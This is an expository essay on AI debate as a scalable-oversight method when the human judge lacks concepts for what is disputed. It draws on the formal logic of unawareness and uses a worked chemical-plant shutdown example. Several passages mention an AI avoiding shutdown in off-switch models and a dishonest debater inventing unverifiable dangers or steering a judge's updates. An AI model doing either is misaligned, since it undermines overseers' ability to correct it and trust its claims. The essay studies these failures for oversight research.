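# AI debate when the judge cannot conceive the possibilities in dispute

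## Debate, explanation and three ways a judge can miss a possibility

AI debate is a procedure for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, usually a person, decides which wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The systems practise against each other and are rewarded according to the judge's verdicts, in the hope that they learn to give answers that withstand an opponent's criticism.

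The judge needs to understand what the debaters disagree about, even if the judge could not answer the question alone. But a dispute between very capable systems could depend on something the judge has no concept for, such as a kind of chemical reaction that nobody has described to them. It is unclear whether a debate can convey such a concept, or whether a patient explanation from a single honest system would do better.

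### Why let the weaker party decide?

Developers of language models already depend on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Where they cannot, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Scalable oversight is the wider problem of supervising systems whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided.

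AI systems can help with the checking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even an expert lawyer would need a very long time to verify that it does what the client wanted. A second AI system, trained to find flaws, could point to a few lines that the lawyer could judge quickly. Irving and colleagues give an example from the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far above human level, is good. But if another copy of AlphaZero answers with a countermove and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score.

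In both cases the judge already has the concepts needed to settle the matter. The lawyer knows what a bad clause looks like, the novice knows which score is higher, and the machines only do the searching. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that this is the typical case. They observe that work on scalable oversight has mostly treated the AI system's advantage as one of computing power, and they think the advantage is more likely to lie in facts about the world that people have not learned. They argue that no computer, however advanced, is likely to solve the worst cases of certain very hard problems, so a system that seems to solve them has probably learned something about which cases actually come up. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Shah and colleagues also cite it as having a grasp of proteins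 far beyond any person's. A debater can state a missing fact in a sentence, but that may not help a judge who also lacks the concepts in which the fact is expressed.

### One round of debate, consultancy and explanation

In the basic game of Irving and colleagues, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and may be told, for example, to favour whichever side said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. The design depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A result from complexity theory lends the idea some formal support, but Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. After training, developers can use the opening answers without running the debate, because the debate was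 meant to shape those answers.

Michael and colleagues ran a fuller version with people in every role. The question concerns a short story that the debaters have read and the judge has not. The judge first gives a probability for each of two possible answers. Each debater then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's, and after that the judge and the debaters take turns. A debater has 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of which can be quoted from the story. On each turn, the judge can ask questions, revises the probabilities, and either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty for another round. The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who ends at 80% on the correct answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.42. The scoring rule rewards judges for reporting the probabilities they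 actually hold, and the penalty discourages them from waiting until the debaters have quoted the whole story.

Consultancy removes one of the debaters. A single consultant argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and then decides. Michael and colleagues had the consultant defend the correct answer half the time and the incorrect one the other half. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person faces one expert who may be misleading them and nobody has a motive to point it out. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, add a variant called open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. They also compare debate and consultancy with a baseline in which the judge answers without help.

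Experiments of this kind usually give the judge the list of possible answers at the start. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose scientific developments that few members of the public would know, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Even so, their judges chose between two written statements, one true and one false. An overseer in a real control room would have no such list, or an incomplete one.

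An explanation protocol is any procedure in which an AI system gives a person information so that the person can decide. Typically, a user asks a chatbot why its answer is right. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that this exchange has the structure of consultancy, and that reading an argument is not enough for the user to know whether to accept its conclusion. The explanation may be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer, so they want the user to test its claims. Suppose a model produces a conference schedule that supposedly has no clashes. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random, such as a speaker being free at a certain hour, and checks it against the records. If the schedule contains a clash, this check exposes it with a probability of at least 1/J, regardless of the model's explanation,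 and further checks add evidence.

This safeguard covers only the requirements somebody has listed. If two sessions need the same sign-language interpreter and no one thought to list interpreters, the organiser can check every item and still miss the clash.

### Not knowing whether, and not having thought of it

The organiser's trouble with the interpreter differs from ordinary doubt. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, distinguishes uncertainty from unawareness. A person who is uncertain about an event can conceive of it but does not know whether it holds, while a person who is unaware of the event does not conceive of it at all. A contingency is a way things might turn out that matters to the decision, and a person's state space is the set of contingencies that person can represent. Uncertainty is doubt about contingencies inside the state space, whereas unawareness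 means that a contingency is missing from it, so the person neither knows that it holds nor knows that they do not know.

Holliday describes an investor who is confident that a firm is profitable, but the firm is losing money and hiding it through a sophisticated type of fraud that the investor has never considered. If someone described the fraud, the investor might realise that none of the earlier checks had ruled it out. More checks of the same sort would only have increased the investor's misplaced confidence.

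Economists have glossed unawareness both as an event not being "present to mind" and as a "lack of conception" of it, and Holliday quotes the two phrases side by side. For the judge of a debate they describe different situations, and a lack of conception may or may not be something the judge can put right. That leaves three gaps, all of them deeper than uncertainty:

- An overlooked contingency. The judge has all the necessary concepts and has not thought of this possibility. Naming it is enough.
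- A learnable concept. The judge lacks the concept but could acquire it, given examples, some groundwork and enough time.
- A concept out of reach. The judge cannot acquire it before the decision is due, or cannot acquire it at all.

Whether debate can help such a judge depends on which of these gaps is present. Irving and colleagues illustrate their method with an example in which a traveller has overlooked something. Two debaters advise the traveller on where to go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and Bali looks better until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller already knew what a passport was and needed only a reminder.

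A judge may lack a concept that they could learn. In an example that Holliday uses, someone understands the statement that Ann and Bob will play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but has no concept of a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light. Hearing the words "correlated equilibrium" would tell this person very little, but a lesson with a few worked examples would probably teach them the concept.

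Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, write that when people can handle a concept mechanically, a judge can verify that a debater followed the procedure, even without understanding the words. But they acknowledge that people routinely reason with concepts they cannot formalise and that, in the hardest case, a sophisticated argument may depend on some that the judge cannot understand. Shah and colleagues add that an AI system's reason for an action may be impossible to put into words. It may come from statistical correlations in a large body of data, or from a concept that has no short description and can be learned only through experience.

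### An example: whether to shut down a plant

Shutdown decisions are a natural place to study this because the AI system often has information that the person with the off switch lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) model such a decision and find that under optimal play, even an AI system assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown. In the constructed example below, which uses invented numbers, the human's list of contingencies is instead missing one.

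An AI system runs a chemical plant, and a human overseer must decide whether the plant continues or shuts down. Continuing is worth +10 if all is well and −100 if the plant fails. Shutting down is always worth 0. The overseer lists two contingencies, "well" and "pump fault". The AI system knows of a third, R, a reaction the overseer has no concept of.

| Contingency | Value of continuing | Overseer's probability | Probability once R is on the list |
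|---|---|---|---|
| Well | +10 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Pump fault | −100 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| R | −100 | not listed | 0.10 |

With only the possibilities on the overseer's list, continuing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. That is more than 0, so continuing looks right. With R included, continuing is worth 0.855 × 10 − 0.045 × 100 − 0.10 × 100 = −5.95, so the right decision is to shut down. The overseer made no arithmetic mistake and was not careless about the pump.

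The new probabilities for "well" and "pump fault" keep their old ratio of 19 to 1. This follows reverse Bayesianism, a rule that the economists Karni and Vierø proposed and that *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) sets out. Under this rule, the relative probabilities of old events stay the same when a person becomes aware of something new. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) presents a model without the rule, arguing that a disclosure can carry information as well as widen awareness. For instance, news of R might reveal something about how hard the pump has been working. Shutting down is still the better choice even if the overseer drops "pump fault" to zero on hearing of R, because continuing would then be worth 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 100 = −1.

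One debater now argues for shutdown and another for continuing. The numbers stay fixed while the overseer's distance from R varies.

Suppose first that the overseer has the concept after all but overlooked the possibility. R is a reaction between the coolant and a cleaning solvent, both familiar from the overseer's training. The debater for shutdown can say that the crew flushed a line with solvent this morning and that the solvent reacts with warm coolant. That one sentence is enough to add the missing row to the table. The remaining dispute is about ordinary evidence. The opponent may reply that the crew drained the line afterwards, and the maintenance log can show whether they did. If the 19 to 1 ratio holds, shutdown is the better choice whenever R has a probability above about 4.3%, so both sides know that the question is whether R's probability exceeds that threshold.

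Naming R helps much less if R is a self-accelerating reaction, one whose product speeds up the reaction that makes it, and the overseer has never met the idea. An overseer who is told that the tank "may go autocatalytic" will probably take this as a warning about the pump, the nearest problem they know. If an inspection then shows that the pump is sound, the overseer will think continuing is worth the full +10, when it is worth about −1.5 because R is still possible. The true warning will have made the overseer more confident in the wrong decision. The debater would do better to show temperature records from tanks that warmed by half a degree in an hour and then by forty degrees in ten minutes, set them beside records from tanks with faulty pumps, and ask the overseer to sort some new ones. That takes time, which the opponent can also use to insist that the pattern only reflects a hot day.

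A lesson does not help if the overseer cannot grasp the concept, perhaps because the decision is due in ten minutes, or because R is a pattern across thousands of sensor readings that the AI system learned from experience and cannot put into words. The debater can still say that there is a danger it cannot explain, with a probability of 0.10, that would be as bad as a pump failure. An overseer who trusted those figures would arrive at −5.95 and correctly shut the plant down without understanding R. But the opponent can deny the danger, or claim that shutting down carries an equally inexplicable danger of its own. The overseer cannot check either claim, and an invented danger with a probability of 0.10 would affect the sum as much as a real one.

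## What the logic of unawareness proves

The overseer of the chemical plant had no row for R in the table. A missing row is different from a row with a very small probability, which ordinary decision theory can handle. Economists and logicians have worked out how the two differ, and one of their results is that the usual mathematical model of knowledge cannot represent an unaware person.

### States, events and knowledge

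The standard model starts from a set Ω of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states. "The pump is faulty", for example, is the set of all states in which it is faulty. When the true state is ω, a person considers some set P(ω) of states possible, and knows an event E if E holds in every one of them:

K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

K(E), the event that the person knows E, is itself an event, so K can be applied to it. ¬E is the set of states outside E, so ¬K(E) is the event that the person does not know E, and K¬K(E) is the event that they know they do not know it.

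In the textbook version of the model, anyone who does not know an event knows that they do not know it, a property called negative introspection. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give a counterexample that the economist Oliver Hart took from building his own home. Suppose a homeowner fails to foresee that city regulations forbid a driveway where he wants one. He does not know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he does not know about them.

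Other economists had hoped to model unawareness by dropping negative introspection and keeping the rest of the model. Dekel and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Sherlock Holmes story. A household has a dog that barks at human intruders and a cat that howls at intruding dogs. The three states are a human intruder (a), a dog intruder (b) and no intruder (c). Watson understands a bark or a howl but does not infer from silence that there is no intruder, so P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. In state c, he does not know {a}, and he does not know that he does not know it, because K¬K({a}) = K({b, c}) = {b}, which excludes c.

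This looks like unawareness of a human intruder, but treating it that way has an odd consequence. Suppose Watson is unaware of an event when he has no positive knowledge of it at any level. Then he is unaware of {a} only in state c, and he is never unaware of {c}. So on the quiet night, state c, he is unaware of a human intruder and yet aware of being unaware of one. This is odd because Watson could reasonably suspect that he has missed something, but he could hardly name what it is while still being unaware of it.

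### The theorem of 1998

Dekel and colleagues then asked what any account of unawareness ought to satisfy. They write U(E) for the set of states in which the person is unaware of E, and leave open how U relates to K except for three axioms:

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E). Someone unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it.
- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. Nobody knows, of a specific event, that they are unaware of it.
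- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). Someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

The proof also requires a property of knowledge called necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, which means that in every state the person knows whatever is true in all states, such as "the pump is faulty or it is not". Any model built from a set P(ω) of possible states has this property, because P(ω) always lies inside Ω.

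The proof takes four steps.

1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
2. Plausibility holds for every event, including the event U(E). So U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. Therefore ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω).
4. By necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω, so ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

U(E) is therefore empty for every E, so there is no state in which the person is unaware of anything. The statement "this person does not know that they are unaware of E" is true in every state, so it is a tautology in the model. A person who was unaware of E would not know this tautology, but under necessitation everyone knows all tautologies.

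Giving up necessitation does not help much. The first three steps still show that a person who is unaware of even one event does not know Ω. If knowledge is monotonic, so that knowing an event means knowing whatever it implies, then someone who does not know Ω knows nothing. Under a milder assumption, weak necessitation, a person who is aware of an event knows trivial truths about it, such as that it implies itself. Together with the three axioms, this assumption implies that someone unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing. None of these models can describe an overseer who understands pumps thoroughly but has never thought of R.

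The axioms apply to a person who has not thought of a possibility. Dekel and colleagues mention a doctor fifty years before their paper who did not foresee AIDS. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know, so the plausibility axiom would no longer have applied to her. The same is true of an overseer who hears the word "autocatalytic" and recognises it as unfamiliar. A debater can end a judge's unawareness in this strict sense by saying a word, though the judge may still lack the concept.

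### Why a low prior is a poor model of an unaware judge

A Bayesian judge assigns probabilities to the states in Ω and updates them as evidence comes in. The judge is certain of Ω in every state, so if K stands for certainty, necessitation holds and the theorem applies. A judge who gives R a tiny probability is nearly certain that R is false, but R is still in the judge's state space.

The two conditions call for different remedies. Suppose the overseer gives R a prior probability of 0.001. Evidence that is 111 times as likely if R is happening as if it is not will raise that probability to 0.10. The overseer can work out in advance which readings would provide such evidence and ask for them. An unaware overseer has no prior probability for R to update, and will interpret the same readings as evidence about the pump.

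A prior of exactly zero is not unawareness either. Someone who gives R probability zero has considered R and ruled it out, and conditioning on evidence will never raise that probability. *Unawareness, Beliefs and Games* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2007) makes the distinction precise. In its model, a person is aware of an event if and only if they assign it a probability, even if that probability is zero, while an unaware person's probability for the event is undefined.

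Modeling an unaware judge as a Bayesian with a low prior on R therefore overstates what truthful evidence can do. In that model, a debater who keeps producing good evidence for R will eventually win, but an unaware judge may keep treating it all as evidence about the pump.

### Describing one plant in two vocabularies

In the standard model, as Dekel and colleagues explain, states are both the analyst's descriptions of how the world might be and the person's own. If the person is unaware of something, their descriptions should leave it out, so that it is neither true nor false in the states they consider possible. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses this idea to build a model in which several people can be unaware of different things.

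The model replaces the single space of states with a lattice of spaces. Each space has its own vocabulary, and some vocabularies are richer than others. For any two spaces, the lattice contains a poorest space at least as rich as both and a richest space no richer than either. A projection maps each state in a richer space to the state that remains when the extra vocabulary is deleted. Most importantly, a person in a rich state may consider possible only states from a poorer space.

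For the plant, two spaces are enough. The AI system's space has three states and the overseer's has two.

| State in the AI system's space | Its projection in the overseer's space |
|---|---|
| All well | Well |
| R under way | Well |
| Pump fault | Pump fault |

The overseer's word "well" covers two situations that the AI system can tell apart. The event that R is under way contains only the middle state of the left-hand column, and its negation contains the other two. The overseer's two states belong to neither event, because the overseer's vocabulary cannot express R or its absence.

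Suppose R is under way and the overseer considers both of their own states possible. The overseer does not know that R is under way, because neither state belongs to that event. And they do not know that they do not know this, because "the overseer does not know R" can also be expressed only in the richer vocabulary. The overseer is therefore unaware of R, but aware of the pump and uncertain about it.

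The model of Heifetz and colleagues satisfies plausibility, KU introspection and AU introspection, yet avoids the theorem's conclusion. K(U(E)) is still empty, but its negation now contains only the states whose vocabulary can express E, and a person who lacks that vocabulary does not know this smaller event. The chain of inclusions therefore ends in the set of states where the person is unaware of E, rather than in the empty set.

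In this model the overseer's factual beliefs are all true, so a debater who checks them will find nothing to correct. After an inspection shows that the pump is sound, the overseer considers only "well" possible. In their vocabulary "well" means that there is no pump fault, which is true even while R is under way. The overseer's mistake is to value "well" at +10, when it covers one situation worth +10 and another worth −100.

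### Agreement and trade under unawareness

A theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976 shows that two people whose awareness is complete must assign the same probability to an event if they share a common prior and their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge. Sharing a common prior means that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Their probabilities are common knowledge if each person knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The theorem supports the idea that an AI system and an overseer with complete awareness would end up agreeing if they began with the same assumptions and discussed the matter honestly.

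The proof is an averaging argument. Let C be the event that is common knowledge. C divides into pieces according to what Ann might have observed, and in each piece Ann gives the event G the same probability, p. Under the common prior, the probability of G given C is an average of her probabilities over these pieces, so it is also p. The same argument with Bob's observations shows that this probability is q, so p = q.

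Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, prove a version of this theorem for people with different awareness. The conditions in the 2007 version of their work are fairly mild. The common prior is now a family of probability distributions, one for each space, and the distribution on a poorer space must match the one on a richer space once the extra distinctions are removed. In some space rich enough to express G, the prior must also give positive probability to the event that everyone's probability for G is common certainty. (Common certainty is like common knowledge, with "assigns probability 1" in place of "knows".) Under those conditions, everyone's probability for G is the same.

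The agreement result therefore still holds, but only for events that everyone is aware of. People can have common certainty of their probabilities for an event G only if they are all aware of G. A person has no probability for an event outside their space, so they can neither agree nor disagree with anyone else's probability for it.

Unawareness weakens the result about trade. In the standard model, two people with a common prior cannot bet against each other when it is common knowledge that both are willing and at least one expects to gain. Heifetz and colleagues show in their 2007 version how unawareness makes such a bet possible. A firm is worth $100 if sales are high and $80 if they are low, with equal probability. An innovation might add $20 and a lawsuit might subtract $20, each with probability one half. The buyer has never thought of the lawsuit, so he values the firm at $100 on average.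 The owner has never thought of the innovation, so she values it at $80. At a price of $90, both expect to gain $10.

Each can also explain why the other is willing to trade. The buyer supposes that the owner is thinking only about sales, values the firm at $90 and so is indifferent to trading at that price. The owner supposes the same about the buyer. So it is common certainty that both are willing to trade, and both actually strictly prefer to. Someone aware of all the possibilities would value the firm at $90 and see no expected gain for either party.

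Under unawareness, it still cannot be common certainty that both parties to a trade strictly expect to gain. The 2007 version proves this for finite models in which the common prior gives positive probability to every state of belief that a party might hold. Meier and Schipper (2014), in *Speculative Trade under Unawareness*, extend it to infinite models. Even a tiny transaction fee therefore rules out speculative trade, because an indifferent party would no longer be willing to trade. *Speculation under unawareness* similarly shows that unawareness cannot generate speculation where the setting assumes common knowledge. Without that assumption, unawareness can generate speculation in some settings, unless awareness meets stronger conditions.

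Two parties can agree about everything that both can express and still favour opposite decisions if the decisive event lies outside one party's space. In the plant, the overseer and the AI system can be commonly certain that each puts the probability of a pump fault at 0.05. They agree on that figure, as the theorem requires, and on its complement of 0.95. But the AI system splits the 0.95 into 0.85 for "all well" and 0.10 for R, which gives continuing an expected value of −6.5. The overseer does not make this split and calculates an expected value of 4.5.

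The overseer is also poorly placed to understand the disagreement, because it can only attribute beliefs to the AI system that fit the overseer's own vocabulary. In that vocabulary, the AI system also assigns a pump fault a probability of 0.05, so the overseer would expect it to accept continuing. If the AI system keeps arguing for shutdown, the overseer can only conclude that it has made a mistake or has some other motive. The AI system can describe exactly what the overseer is missing, but the lattice does not determine whether doing so would be a good strategy.

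Sometimes the disagreement extends to shared events. In the model of Heifetz and colleagues, a person's beliefs about shared events stay the same when the extra vocabulary is removed. Galanis (2008) gives an example in which they change. One person is aware of a theorem that the other has never considered. Their probabilities on the common state space are common knowledge and therefore identical, but the first person uses the theorem to reach a different actual probability, which the second cannot reconstruct. The two can then agree to disagree, and trade. In a debate, a judge might see that both sides accept the same figures and wrongly infer that nothing important separates them.

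### How beliefs should change when the state space grows

Suppose a debater succeeds and R goes on the overseer's list. Bayes' rule covers the case in which evidence rules out some of the old states, but here a new state has appeared. Reverse Bayesianism, the rule from Karni and Vierø behind the plant's revised probabilities, fills the gap. If A and B are events on the old list, P is the old probability and P′ the new one, then

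P′(A) / P′(B) = P(A) / P(B)

If the new contingency R takes a share x of the probability, the rule multiplies the probability of every old contingency by 1 − x. The name "reverse Bayesianism" suits the rule because an ordinary Bayesian update reverses it. An overseer who later rules out R returns to exactly the old probabilities.

The rule does not determine x. Two overseers with the same original table could both follow it, yet one could give R a probability of 0.01 and continue while the other gives it 0.10 and shuts down. Once the judge is aware of R, the debaters still have to make most of their argument, which is about how probable R is.

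There is also some choice about which old events to compare. The original calculation for the plant took R's probability from both old rows. In the lattice, R was already part of the overseer's "well", so all of its probability comes from there. The probability of a pump fault stays at 0.05, and continuing is worth −6.5 instead of −5.95. Philosophers call adding a new contingency "expansion" and splitting an old one "refinement". Both lead to shutdown here, but the choice between them could change the decision if R were less probable.

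The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson make the deeper objection that a new possibility can bear unequally on the old ones, in which case the old ratios ought to change. In one of their examples, a person sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, going into their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise birthday party, which the person had not considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to the two being merely good friends, although the person was aware of both those possibilities from the start.

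The same thing can happen in the plant. Suppose that 20 shifts in every 1,000 have a pump fault, and that the pump's housing runs warm in 18 of them. The overseer believes that it also runs warm in 98 of the other 980. Given a warm housing, the probability of a fault is then 18/116, or about 16%. The overseer now learns of R, which occurs on 80 of those 980 shifts and warms the housing in 72 of them. The remaining 900 shifts produce 90 more warm housings. The probability of a fault given a warm housing falls to 18/180, or 10%, and the odds of a fault fall from about 1:5.4 to 1:9.

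A defender of reverse Bayesianism can split this change into two steps. The overseer first becomes aware of R and keeps the old ratios, then learns, as ordinary evidence, that R warms the housing. That seems reasonable for the plant, where the debater has reported a fact with figures. It is less convincing for the surprise party, because the friend has only offered an idea and reported no fact about the couple.

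The dispute affects the plant decision, because the 4.3% threshold for R assumed that the old ratio of "well" to "pump fault" holds. If hearing about R lowered that ratio below 10 to 1, shutting down would be right even if R had zero probability. If hearing about R eliminated the pump fault, R would need a probability of about 9.1% to justify shutting down. A judge who has just learned of a new contingency therefore has to decide both how likely it is and how far to revise the probabilities of the old ones, and a dishonest debater could try to influence either answer.

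### Can the standard model represent an unaware judge after all?

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the 1998 proof by Dekel and colleagues but think it rules out less than its title suggests. A model often includes states that its author does not intend as actual situations. For example, an economist who studies rational people who doubt one another's rationality needs states in which those people are irrational, to represent the doubts. Fritz and Lederman call a state real if it represents an actual situation and subjective if it helps to specify what somebody knows, and a state can be both. They argue that Dekel and colleagues justified their axioms only at real states, while the proof requires the axioms to hold at every state.

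They give a small model in which this makes the difference. It has four states, of which state 1 is real. In state 1 the person considers all four possible. In each of the others, the person knows exactly which state it is. Awareness depends on which states the person can tell apart conceptually:

| When the person is in | They lack the concepts to separate |
|---|---|
| State 1 | States 2, 3 and 4 |
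| State 2 | States 3 and 4 |
| State 3 | States 2 and 4 |
| State 4 | States 2 and 3 |

A person is aware of an event unless it includes only one of two states that they cannot separate. The person is therefore unaware of the event {2} in states 1, 3 and 4. Necessitation holds everywhere, and all three axioms hold in state 1. But in state 3 the person knows that the state is 3, and so knows that they are unaware of {2}. K(U({2})) is {3, 4}, which is not empty, so the third step of the proof fails. In state 1 the person also knows that they are unaware of something without knowing what it is, which is a sensible attitude for a judge.

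Fritz and Lederman then distinguish three things people mean by awareness. A person may be attending to a possibility, may have the concepts needed to conceive of it, or may be able to process a sentence about it, that is, work out whether it is true. In the original Holmes story, Inspector Gregory has not attended to the fact that the dog did nothing in the night, but he understands it as soon as Holmes points it out. Someone who has never acquired the concept of a black hole cannot conceive of one. And Gregory might fail to process a very complicated sentence about the dog even though he has every concept in it.

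These distinctions matter because Fritz and Lederman have another impossibility proof, which requires its axioms to hold only at real states. It assumes that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B, and that anyone aware of "not A" is aware of A. In the standard model, any event E is the same set of states as "E and Ω", where Ω is the set of all states, so a person aware of E is aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of the empty event, so the person is also aware of the empty event. The empty event is the same set as "the empty event and F" for any event F, so the person is aware of every event.

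Fritz and Lederman answer that the assumption about "and" fails for attending and conceiving if events are sets of states. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" describes the same empty event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole". A person can conceive of that event by thinking about sheep, without having the concept of a black hole. The assumption is more plausible for processing, because processing concerns particular sentences. They conclude that standard models can represent inattention and inability to conceive, but may not be adequate for inability to process.

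A judge who overlooks a contingency, such as the coolant meeting a familiar solvent, is inattentive. A long technical argument made of familiar concepts tests whether the judge can process it. The most important case here is inability to conceive, in which the judge has no concept for what is in dispute, whether or not the judge could learn one. If Fritz and Lederman are right, a standard state space can represent this judge too, provided that the model also records which states the judge can tell apart.

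This does not justify modeling the overseer as a Bayesian with a low prior. When Fritz and Lederman apply their approach to decisions, they start from a full set of probabilities and let the person use only those for events the person is attending to, leaving the rest undefined for that choice. That works well for inattention, because an overseer who knows about solvents and coolant plausibly has an opinion about the two coming into contact that a reminder would bring out. An overseer who has never acquired the concept of a self-accelerating reaction probably has no such opinion. After learning to tell those reactions from ordinary warming, the overseer would still have to form a probability for R from scratch, using whatever evidence the debaters supply.

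## What the theorems about debate assume of the judge

Irving and colleagues supported their proposal with a theorem showing that, with perfect play, a debate can settle questions far harder than any the judge could answer, or even check, alone. The proof replaces the human judge with a simple algorithm that returns a verdict on every statement. Whether the theorem covers the overseer of the chemical plant depends on what happens when a debate's last statement is about R.

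### From one verdict to PSPACE

In Irving and colleagues' model, the judge is a function H: Q → {0, 1} that takes any statement from a set Q and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. The debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power.

How hard a question H can settle depends on how many turns the debaters take before the verdict. If H answers a question q directly, it can only handle problems that are easy to solve. If Alice may first offer a supporting statement x, such as a finished timetable, H only has to check it, and the answer is yes if some x makes H return 1. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice can force a yes only if some x makes H return 1 whatever y Bob chooses. In logical notation, this condition is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where ∃ means "there is" and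 ∀ means "for all".

| Turns before the verdict | Alice can win if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) = 1 | P, easy to solve |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP, easy to check |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns is one example. A standard result in complexity theory is that any PSPACE problem can be written as the formula in the last row of the table, with a suitable H. The theorem follows almost at once, because a debate with perfect play determines whether that formula is true.

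The theorem holds "with a suitable H", so a mathematician can choose a judge to fit each problem, whereas a plant's overseer is already fixed. If H is fixed in advance, the formula is still either true or false, and perfect play still determines which, but the result is only as good as H's verdicts on the final statements. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies.

### Counting primes by halving

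The best illustration is a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to a large limit. For a limit of 2¹⁰⁰, the best algorithm cited would need roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion. The debate takes about 100 rounds. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half, and the debate continues until a single number is left.

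In a small invented debate, Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

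The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up and then tests whether 15 is prime. Since 15 equals 3 × 5, Alice loses. She could have put her error in a different range, but she could not have avoided one, because the parts had to add up to a false total. If she had said six and split it honestly, Bob would have had no false count to attack.

Irving and colleagues apply the same method to a long simulation, such as one of a physical process that runs for an exponential number of steps. Alice gives the state at the end and at the midpoint, and Bob says which half contains the error. They repeat this on the chosen half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge must be able to check.

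The outcome of a debate like this depends entirely on the last statement, the leaf claim. In the example, the leaf claim is "15 is prime", which H can test. H has to return 0 or 1 for every leaf claim and has no output for a claim it doesn't understand.

### Judges who forget and judges who follow rules

The model still allows for a judge who has overlooked something. In the holiday debate, the traveller had forgotten the passport and did not know about the expedited service. H can represent this by returning one verdict on the two destinations alone and another when the statement includes the passport. The judge need not think of the passport in advance, because the formula ranges over everything the debaters could say, and a strong debater will find the statement that matters. Debate therefore corrects this kind of oversight, provided that the judge understands the reminder and assesses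 it correctly.

The PSPACE result also holds for a judge who can follow only a few statements at a time, as long as the statements are of polynomial length. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which a person can follow only three at a time. They expect real people to make more mistakes under these conditions.

When checking is mechanical, the judge may not need to understand the concept in dispute. Someone who has never heard of prime numbers can still verify that 3 × 5 = 15 and follow an instruction to rule against whoever called 15 prime. A judge can also check some logical inferences that contain unfamiliar words, such as Irving and colleagues' example from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics.

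The plant could use this approach if R had a mechanical test. Suppose the test is whether the tank's rate of warming doubles three times within ten minutes. The overseer could check this with a thermometer and a clock. But Bob could reply that a hot afternoon produces the same pattern, and the dispute would then be about whether the test detects R. The definition in the question settles what counts as a correct test for primes, but somebody has to judge whether a test for R fits the danger. The overseer has no concept of the danger to compare the test with.

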